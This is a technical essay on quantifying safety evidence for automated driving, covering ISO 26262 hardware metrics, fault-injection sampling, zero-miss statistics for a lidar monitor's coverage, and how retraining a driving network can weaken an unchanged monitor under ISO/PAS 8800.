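A failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) is a table that lists each way an element can fail, how often it does so and with what diagnostic coverage. Engineers enter the hardware failure rates in FIT (failures per billion hours), and multiply each rate by the fraction of failures the diagnostics don't cover to get the rate that remains. *EDA Tools and Methodologies for Reliable Nanoelectronic Systems* (Augusto da Silva, 2022) gives the example of a 131,072-bit data memory that fails at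 3.715 FIT. An error-correcting code handles 99% of its single faults, which leaves 0.037 FIT.

The failure rates come from reliability handbooks. *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262* (Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan) lists three that ISO 26262 accepts: IEC TR 62380, SN 29500 and the FIDES Guide. Engineers then divide a chip's total rate among its failure modes, either equally or by the area of the circuits involved. Diagnostic coverage is an average weighted by these rates, so the division can matter as much as the test results. For example, if a chip fails at 100 FIT, its safety mechanisms might catch 99.9% of calculation errors but only 60% of clock errors. If engineers divide the rate equally, about 20 FIT remain and the chip's coverage is about 80%. If they divide it by area and the calculation circuits fill 90% of the chip, about 4 FIT remain and the coverage is about 96%.

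Fault injection supplies the coverage figures. According to Augusto da Silva, the standard's fault list contains signals stuck at 0 or 1 and brief upsets, at every input and output of every logic gate. A circuit with ten such points has 20 possible permanent faults, because each point can be stuck at 0 or at 1. The tester classifies each fault as safe, detected or undetected, and undetected faults count against the design.

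### Three metrics and their targets

ISO 26262 sets targets for three quantities:

- single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total failure rate
- latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total failure rate − single-point rate − residual rate)
- probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) ≈ single-point rate + residual rate + latent rate

Single-point faults can violate a safety goal by themselves and have no safety mechanism to control them. Residual faults are those an existing mechanism fails to control. The PMHF is the average probability per hour, over the hardware's lifetime, that random failures violate a safety goal. Augusto da Silva takes the PMHF formula from IEC 61508. This formula overstates the danger from latent faults, which do harm only when a second fault occurs.

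| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

Rich and colleagues list the same values as Augusto da Silva, although they worked from a 2016 draft of the current edition. A safety argument should cite the tables in the 2018 text of Part 5. Augusto da Silva calls the targets mandatory from ASIL B upwards, but the clauses that set them put ASIL B in parentheses, which turn a requirement into a recommendation under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2011). Part 5 also lets engineers study the faults that could violate the safety goal one by one, as an alternative to the PMHF.

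A fault in the lidar monitor's processor could by itself violate the safety goal of avoiding unnecessary emergency braking. Suppose the processor fails at 100 FIT with 99% coverage, which leaves 1 FIT uncovered. The circuit that checks it fails at 20 FIT, and a start-up test finds 90% of those failures, which leaves 2 FIT latent. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%, the latent fault metric is 1 − 2/119, or 98.3%, and the PMHF is 3 FIT. All three meet ASIL D. Adding a voltage regulator that fails at 10 FIT with 50% coverage raises the PMHF to 8 FIT, which still meets ASIL D, but lowers the single-point fault metric to 95.4%, which meets only ASIL B.

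Percentages can also make a design look better than it is, because safe faults count towards the total failure rate. If the same hardware had another 470 FIT of safe faults, its single-point fault metric would reach 99%, but dangerous failures would be as frequent as before and the PMHF would stay at 8 FIT.

### Where the calculation stops working

This calculation is valid because engineers can count the faults, look up the failure rates and treat the coverage as a fixed property of the hardware. For example, an error-correcting code repairs a flipped bit whatever the weather or traffic. These conditions fail one after another as the protection moves from correcting faults in the chip to monitoring how the vehicle drives.

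| Protection | Countable faults | Known rates | Coverage independent of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code against memory faults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lidar monitor against hardware faults in the network's computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lidar monitor against missed pedestrians when nothing is broken | No | Only from driving data | No |

Bit flips in the network's computer occur at a known rate, but the lidar monitor may prevent the resulting collision when a van is 40 metres away and fail to prevent it when the van is 15 metres away. There is no handbook rate for how often an intact network misses a pedestrian, and nobody can list every combination of clothing, light and background that might cause a miss.

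Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW handled this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away until it asks for help. They accept that perception will occasionally fail. They keep the standard's idea of calculating how component failures add up to harm, but let the failure probabilities depend on conditions such as weather and the movement of other vehicles. For a brief danger, such as a car cutting in, they use:

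injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of a hazardous reaction × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

They take the rate of the situation from fleet data and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. Bench tests can contribute to the two factors in between. For the example car, the definition of a demand already includes the harm, so the formula becomes shorter:

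rate of unprevented harm = rate of demands × (1 − monitor coverage)

If the network creates a demand on the monitor every 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, one harmful event per million hours remains, or 1,000 FIT. A processor that fails at 100 FIT with 99% diagnostic coverage leaves 1 FIT. The network's residual rate is a thousand times higher at the same coverage because its demands occur a thousand times as often as the processor's failures. The PMHF limits don't apply to an intact network's mistakes, but matching ASIL D's 10 FIT would require 99.99% monitor coverage.

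### How many faults to inject

Even a countable fault list is usually too long to test completely. Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, observed that researchers routinely injected a random selection of faults without stating how much confidence the results deserved. Their formula gives the number of injections n needed for a chosen precision:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

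N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t is about 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. If p is unknown, testers use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini et al., 2023) checks this approach on two image-recognition networks. ResNet-20 has 17 million possible stuck-bit faults in its weights, and injecting all of them took 37 days. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the formula requires only 16,625 injections. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults but needs 14 more injections, because once a fault list is long, its length hardly affects the required sample size.

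Those 16,625 injections give a reliable failure rate for ResNet-20 as a whole, but only 27 of them fall in its first layer. The researchers needed 307,650 injections to compare layers with the same precision, and 4.9 million to compare every bit position in every layer. They reduced the 4.9 million to 207,837 by estimating p for each bit position from how much a flip changes the weights. *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) likewise found that a badly planned statistical campaign missed some of the critical parts of a network. A team that wants a separate result for rain or for pedestrians also needs a separate sample for each.

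The margin of error carries over into the hardware metrics, so Efody gives a margin for the estimated rates and then for the metrics. If measured coverage is 99% with a margin of one percentage point, an element that fails at 100 FIT could have a residual failure rate anywhere from 0 to 2 FIT, which is too wide a range for ASIL D. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 38,000 injections.

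A small margin of error also applies only to what the tester sampled. *ESupNNet* (2026) presents a neural network that detects errors caused by bit flips in another network's parameters. Its fault injection data have a margin of error below 2% at 99% confidence, even in the worst case. This margin comes from sampling faults in networks that classify standard image collections, so a carmaker could not use it to judge how well the detector works on images from the road.

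### Runs without a miss

Simulators can inject tens of thousands of faults into a network in hours, but the bench run described by Yuan and Kurdahi takes 12 minutes. For bench tests, a simpler calculation is often more useful. If the monitor's true coverage is c, it catches n independent demands in a row with probability cⁿ. A team that sees no miss can claim a coverage of at least c with 95% confidence if this probability is no more than 5%:

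n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Claimed coverage | Demands, all caught | Bench time at 12 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 599 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 5,991 hours |

These times include only the runs with the monitor on. They triple if the team also performs a reference run and a monitor-off run on the bench for each one.

A monitor's true coverage has to be considerably higher than the claimed coverage for it to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true coverage of exactly 99% would catch all 299 demands only 5% of the time, while one with 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. A team that wants to allow for one miss can plan 473 runs instead, but it must decide this before the test. If it plans 299 runs, sees a miss and keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

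Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate of the miss probability, (misses + 1) / (demands + 2). It treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test and averages over those that remain plausible afterwards. For 299 demands without a miss, it gives a miss probability of 1/301, or a coverage of 99.7%. This is a reasonable best estimate for a risk calculation, but it should not be claimed as the guaranteed minimum coverage.

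### Why 300 variants are not 300 demands

Both the sample-size formula and the zero-miss formula treat the runs as Bernoulli trials. Ruospo and colleagues say this requires two possible outcomes, a fixed number of trials, independence between trials, and the same probability of success in every trial. Bench campaigns violate independence more easily than the other requirements.

Suppose a team takes 30 scenes and makes ten variants of each by repainting the van, moving it by a metre or adding drizzle. The monitor passes all 300 runs. If the variants of a scene always share one result, the team has really made 30 observations, which support a coverage of 90%. A common correction from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

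effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per scene, and ρ runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones and support a claim of just under 95%. ρ cannot be estimated from a campaign without a miss, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count scenes instead of runs. Variants are still useful for finding the monitor's limits, such as the shortest distance at which it can stop the car.

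To support the coverage claim, the team should draw scenes at random from different places and days. Runs from a targeted search don't qualify, because the search favors failures. If the network's real misses are too rare to supply 299 scenes, the team can rebuild ordinary recorded scenes in the simulator and delete the obstacle from the object list. This assumes that the lidar detects obstacles no more easily in these scenes than in the ones the network really misses. The assumption is plausible for misses at night, because darkness does not affect lidar much, but doubtful for misses in heavy rain.

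Assuming that sensors fail independently can reduce testing even further, but this assumption needs just as much care. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If they fail independently, the Bayesian estimates imply that the car will fail to react about once in 91,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops. But even a rare shared cause that blinds two sensors would invalidate that estimate, and Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background.

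### Monitor coverage as a weighted average

Results for different types of demand need weighting in the same way as results for different distances. Suppose the lidar monitor prevents the harm in 95% of demands that involve a stopped vehicle and 50% of those that involve a pedestrian stepping out. If 80% of real demands involve a stopped vehicle and the rest involve a pedestrian, its overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If 80% involve a pedestrian instead, the same test results give a coverage of 59%.

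Fault injection researchers have used this kind of average for decades. In *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) studied how to estimate a system's coverage, with confidence limits, from faults divided into classes. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to bit flips in neural networks. They group each layer's values into ranges where a flip changes the value by a similar amount, measure the failure rate in each range, and weight that rate by how often values in the range occur when the network runs without faults.

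On a small network, ResNet8, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes to test the intermediate results. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and was less accurate when the researchers compared both methods with a complete campaign. The comparison favors TreeFI somewhat, because the earlier method was designed for stored weights. For stored weights, TreeFI reduced the number of injections by a factor of 6 to 18. On a larger network, the two methods gave different failure rates, but the rates matched once the researchers applied TreeFI's weighting to the earlier method's results.

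TreeFI can take its weights from a fault-free run, because the values in a network are easy to record. Fault injection cannot supply the weights for the lidar monitor, so the team has to find the network's misses in representative driving data, sort them into classes, and repeat both steps after retraining.

Estimating the share of demands that involve a pedestrian takes a great deal of driving. At one demand every 10,000 hours, the team needs 400,000 hours of data to record 40 demands. If 8 of the 40 involve a pedestrian, the true share could be from 9% to 36% at 95% confidence. That puts the overall coverage between 79% and 91%, a range that more bench runs would not narrow.

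BMW's approach reduces the problem by measuring how often a situation occurs separately from how well the system handles it. Werling and colleagues use customer cars with older sensors for the first measurement and a smaller development fleet with the new sensors for the second. They re-enact rare situations on a test track, using speeds, angles and positions from the fleet data. The example car's team could similarly count how often cars approach stopped vehicles, measure how often the network misses one, and multiply the two.

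Bires and colleagues also use a standard rule to divide a limited number of injections among classes, giving each class a share proportional to its weight times √(r(1 − r)), where r is its expected failure rate. With the 80/20 mix, 1,000 runs would split into about 635 with vehicles and 365 with pedestrians. This split gives the most precise overall figure, but a team that also wants a precise figure for pedestrians alone would need more pedestrian runs.

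Some real demands, such as a load falling from a lorry, will not belong to any class the team has tested. The cautious approach is to count them as missed. If they make up 5% of demands, the overall coverage falls from 86% to 82%.

### Writing the claim

"The monitor has 99% coverage" could refer to stuck bits in its processor, missed vans on a dry road or all collisions that the network would cause. A defensible claim keeps these apart. For the example car, it might contain the following lines, with invented results:

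| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor hardware, for unnecessary braking | Single-point fault metric 99.2%, latent fault metric 98.3%, PMHF 3 FIT | Handbook failure rates, FMEDA and fault injection in the chip design |
| Stopped vehicle, dry road, lost at 25 m or more | Monitor coverage at least 99%, with 95% confidence | 299 independent demands, no miss |
| Stopped vehicle, heavy rain, lost at 40 m or more | Monitor coverage at least 90%, with 95% confidence | 29 independent demands, no miss |
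| Pedestrian who appears within 15 m | No claim to avoid the collision | Impact speeds with and without the monitor |
| False alarms | At most one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence | 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without one |

The false-alarm line uses the zero-miss calculation with hours in place of runs. If no false alarms occur in T hours, the false-alarm rate is at most about 3/T per hour at 95% confidence.

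Below the table, the team should state the assumptions the figures depend on. For the example car, these include a top speed of 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the versions of the network and monitor, and bench lidar data that match real scans in the same weather. If the team also gives an overall coverage figure, it should state the mix of demands and the driving data behind it.

Engineers should not multiply or average hardware coverage and monitor coverage, because the two are shares of different totals. To combine them for one safety goal, engineers should convert each into a rate of remaining failures and add the rates, counting each failure only once.

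### Evidence and targets in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has no target table for learned components like the one for hardware. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It has separate subclauses on categories of evidence, on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and on evaluating the finished argument. The claim for the example car fits this approach because its percentages mean little without written reasons for choosing the classes and for treating the runs as independent.

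*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, first separates the parts that ISO 26262 still covers from those that need ISO/PAS 8800. In the example car, ISO 26262 covers the hardware metrics, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the evidence about the network's misses. If the monitor were learned, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover it too, because its scope includes AI used as a safety mechanism.

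According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for the AI system partly from insufficiencies that developers find during operation. Coverage per class shows where such a requirement would help most. With the 80/20 mix, the monitor fails in 14 of 100 demands, and 10 of those involve pedestrians. If the network missed half as many pedestrians, 9 failures would remain from the same amount of driving, whereas a monitor that never failed with a stopped vehicle would leave 10 failures.

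The developers still need to know what failure rate is acceptable. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 because it presupposes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components, and the existing standards give no method for doing this at Level 3. They require the automated system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, with an added safety factor. Their example uses an illustrative rate of 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of driving.

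With one demand every 10,000 hours and a monitor coverage of 86%, the example car would have 14,000 unprevented collisions per billion hours. If one in ten caused a severe or fatal injury, the limit of 150 injuries would allow only 1,500 collisions, before applying the safety factor. The developers could meet this limit by raising the coverage to 98.5%, or by improving the network until it created a demand only once every 93,000 hours. To show the higher coverage, the monitor would have to handle 199 independent demands without a miss, drawn from the real mix of demands, which would take about 40 hours on the bench. Showing the lower demand rate would take about 280,000 hours of driving without a demand.

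## Keeping the evidence valid when the model is retrained

The coverage claim for the example car applies to one version of the network, and developers will soon want to replace it with a version retrained on new recordings. The lidar monitor's coverage figure may not hold for the new version, even if the monitor is unchanged. The figure is an average over the demands that the old network created, and the new network creates different ones.

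### How a better network can weaken an unchanged monitor

Suppose again that the monitor prevents harm in 95% of demands involving a stopped vehicle and 50% of those involving a pedestrian stepping out. An early version of the network creates one demand per 1,000 km, a rate far too high for a finished car. Retraining halves that rate, mainly because the network learns to stop for vehicles.

| Per 1,000 km | Before retraining | After retraining |
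|---|---|---|
| Demands with a stopped vehicle | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Demands with a pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Accidents without the monitor | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Monitor coverage | 86% | 68% |
| Accidents with the monitor | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The network is twice as safe by itself, but the car has 14% more accidents. A team that still assumed 86% coverage would predict 0.07 accidents, less than half the true figure.

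Lower coverage does not necessarily mean more accidents. If pedestrian demands had stayed at 0.20, coverage would have fallen to 72.5%, but accidents would also have fallen, to 0.11. Accidents rose because the network got worse at handling pedestrians, where the monitor is weak.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse this problem for any program paired with a checker. They conclude that coverage depends on both the program and the checker, so nobody can measure it for the checker alone. For example, a programmer might fix a bug that the checker always caught and introduce another that it never catches. An improvement to the program is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without adding any. For a driving network, the remaining failures must also not become harder to catch. If the old network braked too weakly for a pedestrian and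 the new one doesn't brake at all, both fail, but the new one leaves the monitor less time to act.

Popov and Strigini also warn against weighting coverage by how often each situation occurs. Suppose the car meets nine stopped vehicles for every pedestrian who steps out. Weighting by encounters gives a coverage of 90.5%. But if the network is six times as likely to fail with a pedestrian as with a stopped vehicle, pedestrians account for 40% of the demands, and the true coverage is 77%. Retraining can change that ratio even if the traffic stays the same.

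### Five stages of one driving network

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured the effect in the CARLA simulator. Their car resembled the example car. A single neural network drove it at up to 50 km/h, and a lidar monitor with no learned parts could trigger emergency braking. The monitor compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and calculated whether the car still had room to stop. They saved the network at five stages of its training and left the monitor unchanged.

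Combining trips from 150 starting points in a simulated city with four traffic levels and four random seeds gave 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network drove every scenario without the monitor until the vehicle crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers then used a paired replay to test the monitor on the exact crash that the network had caused in each recorded run. They repeated the run with the same starting conditions and driving commands, but with the monitor active. Until two seconds before the recorded crash, the monitor could raise alerts but not brake. If it had been able to brake from the start, a false alarm could have slowed the car early in the run, and the car might never have met the hazard.

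The table shows the results for the default traffic level, with 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles in the city.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 1 and 2, training nearly halved the crash rate without reducing coverage. Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but coverage fell so far that the monitored car crashed slightly more often. Coverage also dropped at stage 3, when the network had become less safe, so a team cannot predict coverage from the network's crash rate.

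The effect was largest with twice as many vehicles on the road. The stage 5 network caused 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 network when each drove without the monitor, but 18% more when the monitor was active. The monitored car got worse between these stages at all four traffic levels. On average, it had 0.174 crashes per kilometre at stage 5. A calculation using the stage 2 coverage would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

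The monitor was still worth having, since it prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage and traffic level.

### How far the result applies

Even at its best, the driver in this experiment crashed about every 3.4 km in default traffic, and a more mature production network could have a quite different mix of failures. The five versions also came from a single training run, so the study cannot show how often training has this effect.

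By design, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. A real car that braked for all of them would be unusable and probably be hit from behind.

The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance, but the 18% increase is less certain. Each version drove 600 runs per traffic level, with at most one crash per run. The increase compares at most 150 unprevented crashes with 240 over a longer distance, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. The increases at the other traffic levels make chance a less likely cause, although all four levels used the same routes.

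In an earlier workshop presentation of the same project, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported a smaller effect, with coverage falling from 82% at stage 2 to 74% at stage 5. Precision, the share of alerts that were justified, fell from 63% at stage 1 to 10% at stage 5. But precision falls whenever crashes become rarer relative to the distance driven, so a drop in precision is weak evidence that a monitor has become less effective.

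No one seems to have independently replicated the effect yet. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that it exists and that a safety argument therefore cannot assume it is rare. This is a fair reading of their results, and it is enough to require a new coverage estimate after retraining.

They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the network would make the problem worse, and it plausibly could. A fleet that records every justified intervention collects the demands the monitor caught. Training on those recordings teaches the network to avoid failures the monitor can already handle and leaves the others in place. Developers should therefore also train on cases the monitor missed, including those found in simulation.

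### Finding the new failures

In machine learning, a "negative flip" is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can have a lower overall error rate and still fail on different cases. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new classes, and they can affect cases the old model classified with high confidence. Teaching the example network to recognise electric scooters could therefore make it miss some pedestrians it used to detect.

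To find negative flips, the team can run both versions on the same recorded drives. Suppose the old network misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 150. If the new network detects 110 of the pedestrians the old one missed but misses 60 that the old one detected, then 40% of its misses are new. The team can then inject those 60 misses in the simulator and check whether the monitor brakes in time.

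This takes computing time but no new driving. The team must leave out any recordings that the developers used for retraining, because the new network will do unusually well on those. Recorded drives cannot show how the new network's driving changes what happens next. If it approaches junctions faster, it will create demands that the recordings don't contain. The team also needs simulated runs in which the new network drives, followed by a paired replay of every crash. Exact replay requires a software simulation, since runs on a hardware-in-the-loop bench vary.

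### What to keep and what to rerun

For bit flips caused by radiation, Popov and Strigini accept that a coverage figure from fault injection remains valid outside the experiment, provided that the artificial radiation has the same mix and spatial distribution as natural radiation. Stronger radiation then produces the same faults more often. They see no comparable argument for software design faults, because an injected fault may be much easier or harder to detect than the real ones. The same problem applies to a network's errors, and their distribution changes with each retraining.

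For the example car, this leads to the following rules, provided that the monitor's hardware, software and settings have not changed.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, self-tests and diagnostic coverage of the monitor's hardware | Keep | The network does not affect them |
| The monitor's configuration checks and responses to its own faults | Keep | The network does not affect them |
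| The monitor's timing | Keep if it shares no processor, memory or data link with the network | A larger network can slow down shared hardware |
| Lidar detection in fixed scenes | Keep | The network is not part of the test |
| Monitor coverage for a narrow class, such as a van lost at 25 m on a dry road | Keep, but check a sample | The new network may approach at a different speed or angle |
| Effects of bit flips in the network | Rerun | Different weights may now be critical |
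| Demand rate, mix of demands and overall monitor coverage | Rerun | All three depend on the network's errors |
| Scenes in which both the network and the lidar miss an obstacle | Rerun | The new network may fail more often where the lidar is weak |
| False alarms in ordinary driving | Rerun | The new network may drive differently |

False alarms are easy to overlook because the monitor's threshold has not changed. But if the new network brakes later than the old one, the required deceleration may pass that threshold before the network brakes, and the monitor will intervene even though the network was about to brake.

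Results for a broad class need more care than those for a narrow one, because the mix of cases within the class can change. The 50% coverage for pedestrians might be an average of 90% for those far away and 10% for those close to the car, with equal numbers of each. If 80% of the new network's pedestrian demands occur at close range, coverage for the class falls to 26%. Recalculating only the shares of vehicles and pedestrians would miss this drop.

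Retraining changes the network's internal values, so a monitor that reads them needs a completely new coverage campaign. Developers may first have to retrain the monitor or reset its threshold.

With the new figures, the team can check whether the update makes the car safer:

new demand rate × (1 − new coverage) < old demand rate × (1 − old coverage)

In the example, the new rate of 0.5 demands per 1,000 km requires coverage above 72%, so pedestrians may account for at most 51% of demands. If they account for 60%, the update fails. The developers could train the network further on pedestrians or improve the monitor before releasing the update. If accidents differ greatly in severity, the team should compare expected injuries instead.

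Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that reassessing the whole system after every change takes much more work than assessing the network and monitor separately. A team can reduce this work by releasing fewer, larger updates and automating the comparison on recorded drives. It should reassess even updates that look small, since a small change in the weights can cause negative flips.

### Detecting a shift on the road

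The mix of demands can also change without an update, for instance when more pedestrians are out at dusk in winter. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 requires developers to define a process for field monitoring after release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more frequent interventions among the signs of a shrinking safety margin.

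In the retraining example, however, that sign would be misleading, because the monitor's successful interventions fall by 60%, from 0.86 to 0.34 per 1,000 km, while accidents increase. Accident counts would not reveal the problem quickly either, because the expected number over 100,000 km rises only from 14 to 16. The share of interventions involving pedestrians is a much clearer signal, rising from 12% to 44%.

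*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends writing down five things for each condition that a team monitors. For the example car, they could be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The mix of demands is the same as in the coverage claim |
| Signal | The type of each successful intervention, reviewed daily |
| Threshold | At least 10 of 40 interventions involve a pedestrian |
| Response and deadline | Stop the rollout and restore the old network within two days |
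| Responsible person | The safety manager for the vehicle |

A batch of 40 interventions would reach this threshold by chance about once in 70 batches with the old mix, but almost every batch would reach it with the new one. The new network would produce 40 interventions in about 118,000 km, which 1,000 cars driving 50 km a day would cover in less than three days. Someone has to remove the false alarms first. The team should also review collisions and near misses in which the monitor did nothing, because its intervention log does not include them.

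### Retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on safety measures during operation. One of its subclauses covers retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. Others cover periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection and field risk evaluation. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers need a way to respond to unacceptable risks found in operation, and any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* adds that the safety requirements may also need adjusting during operation.

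The re-approval rule clearly applies to the retrained network, but less clearly to the lidar monitor, which contains no AI and has not changed. A team could follow the rule for the network and still keep an outdated coverage figure for the monitor.

Another requirement helps to close this gap. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any safety requirements that the AI system fails to meet or meets for only some inputs. That team can then add measures against those weaknesses. After each retraining, developers should also report the new network's negative flips and estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, because the monitor's engineers need those frequencies to recalculate its coverage.
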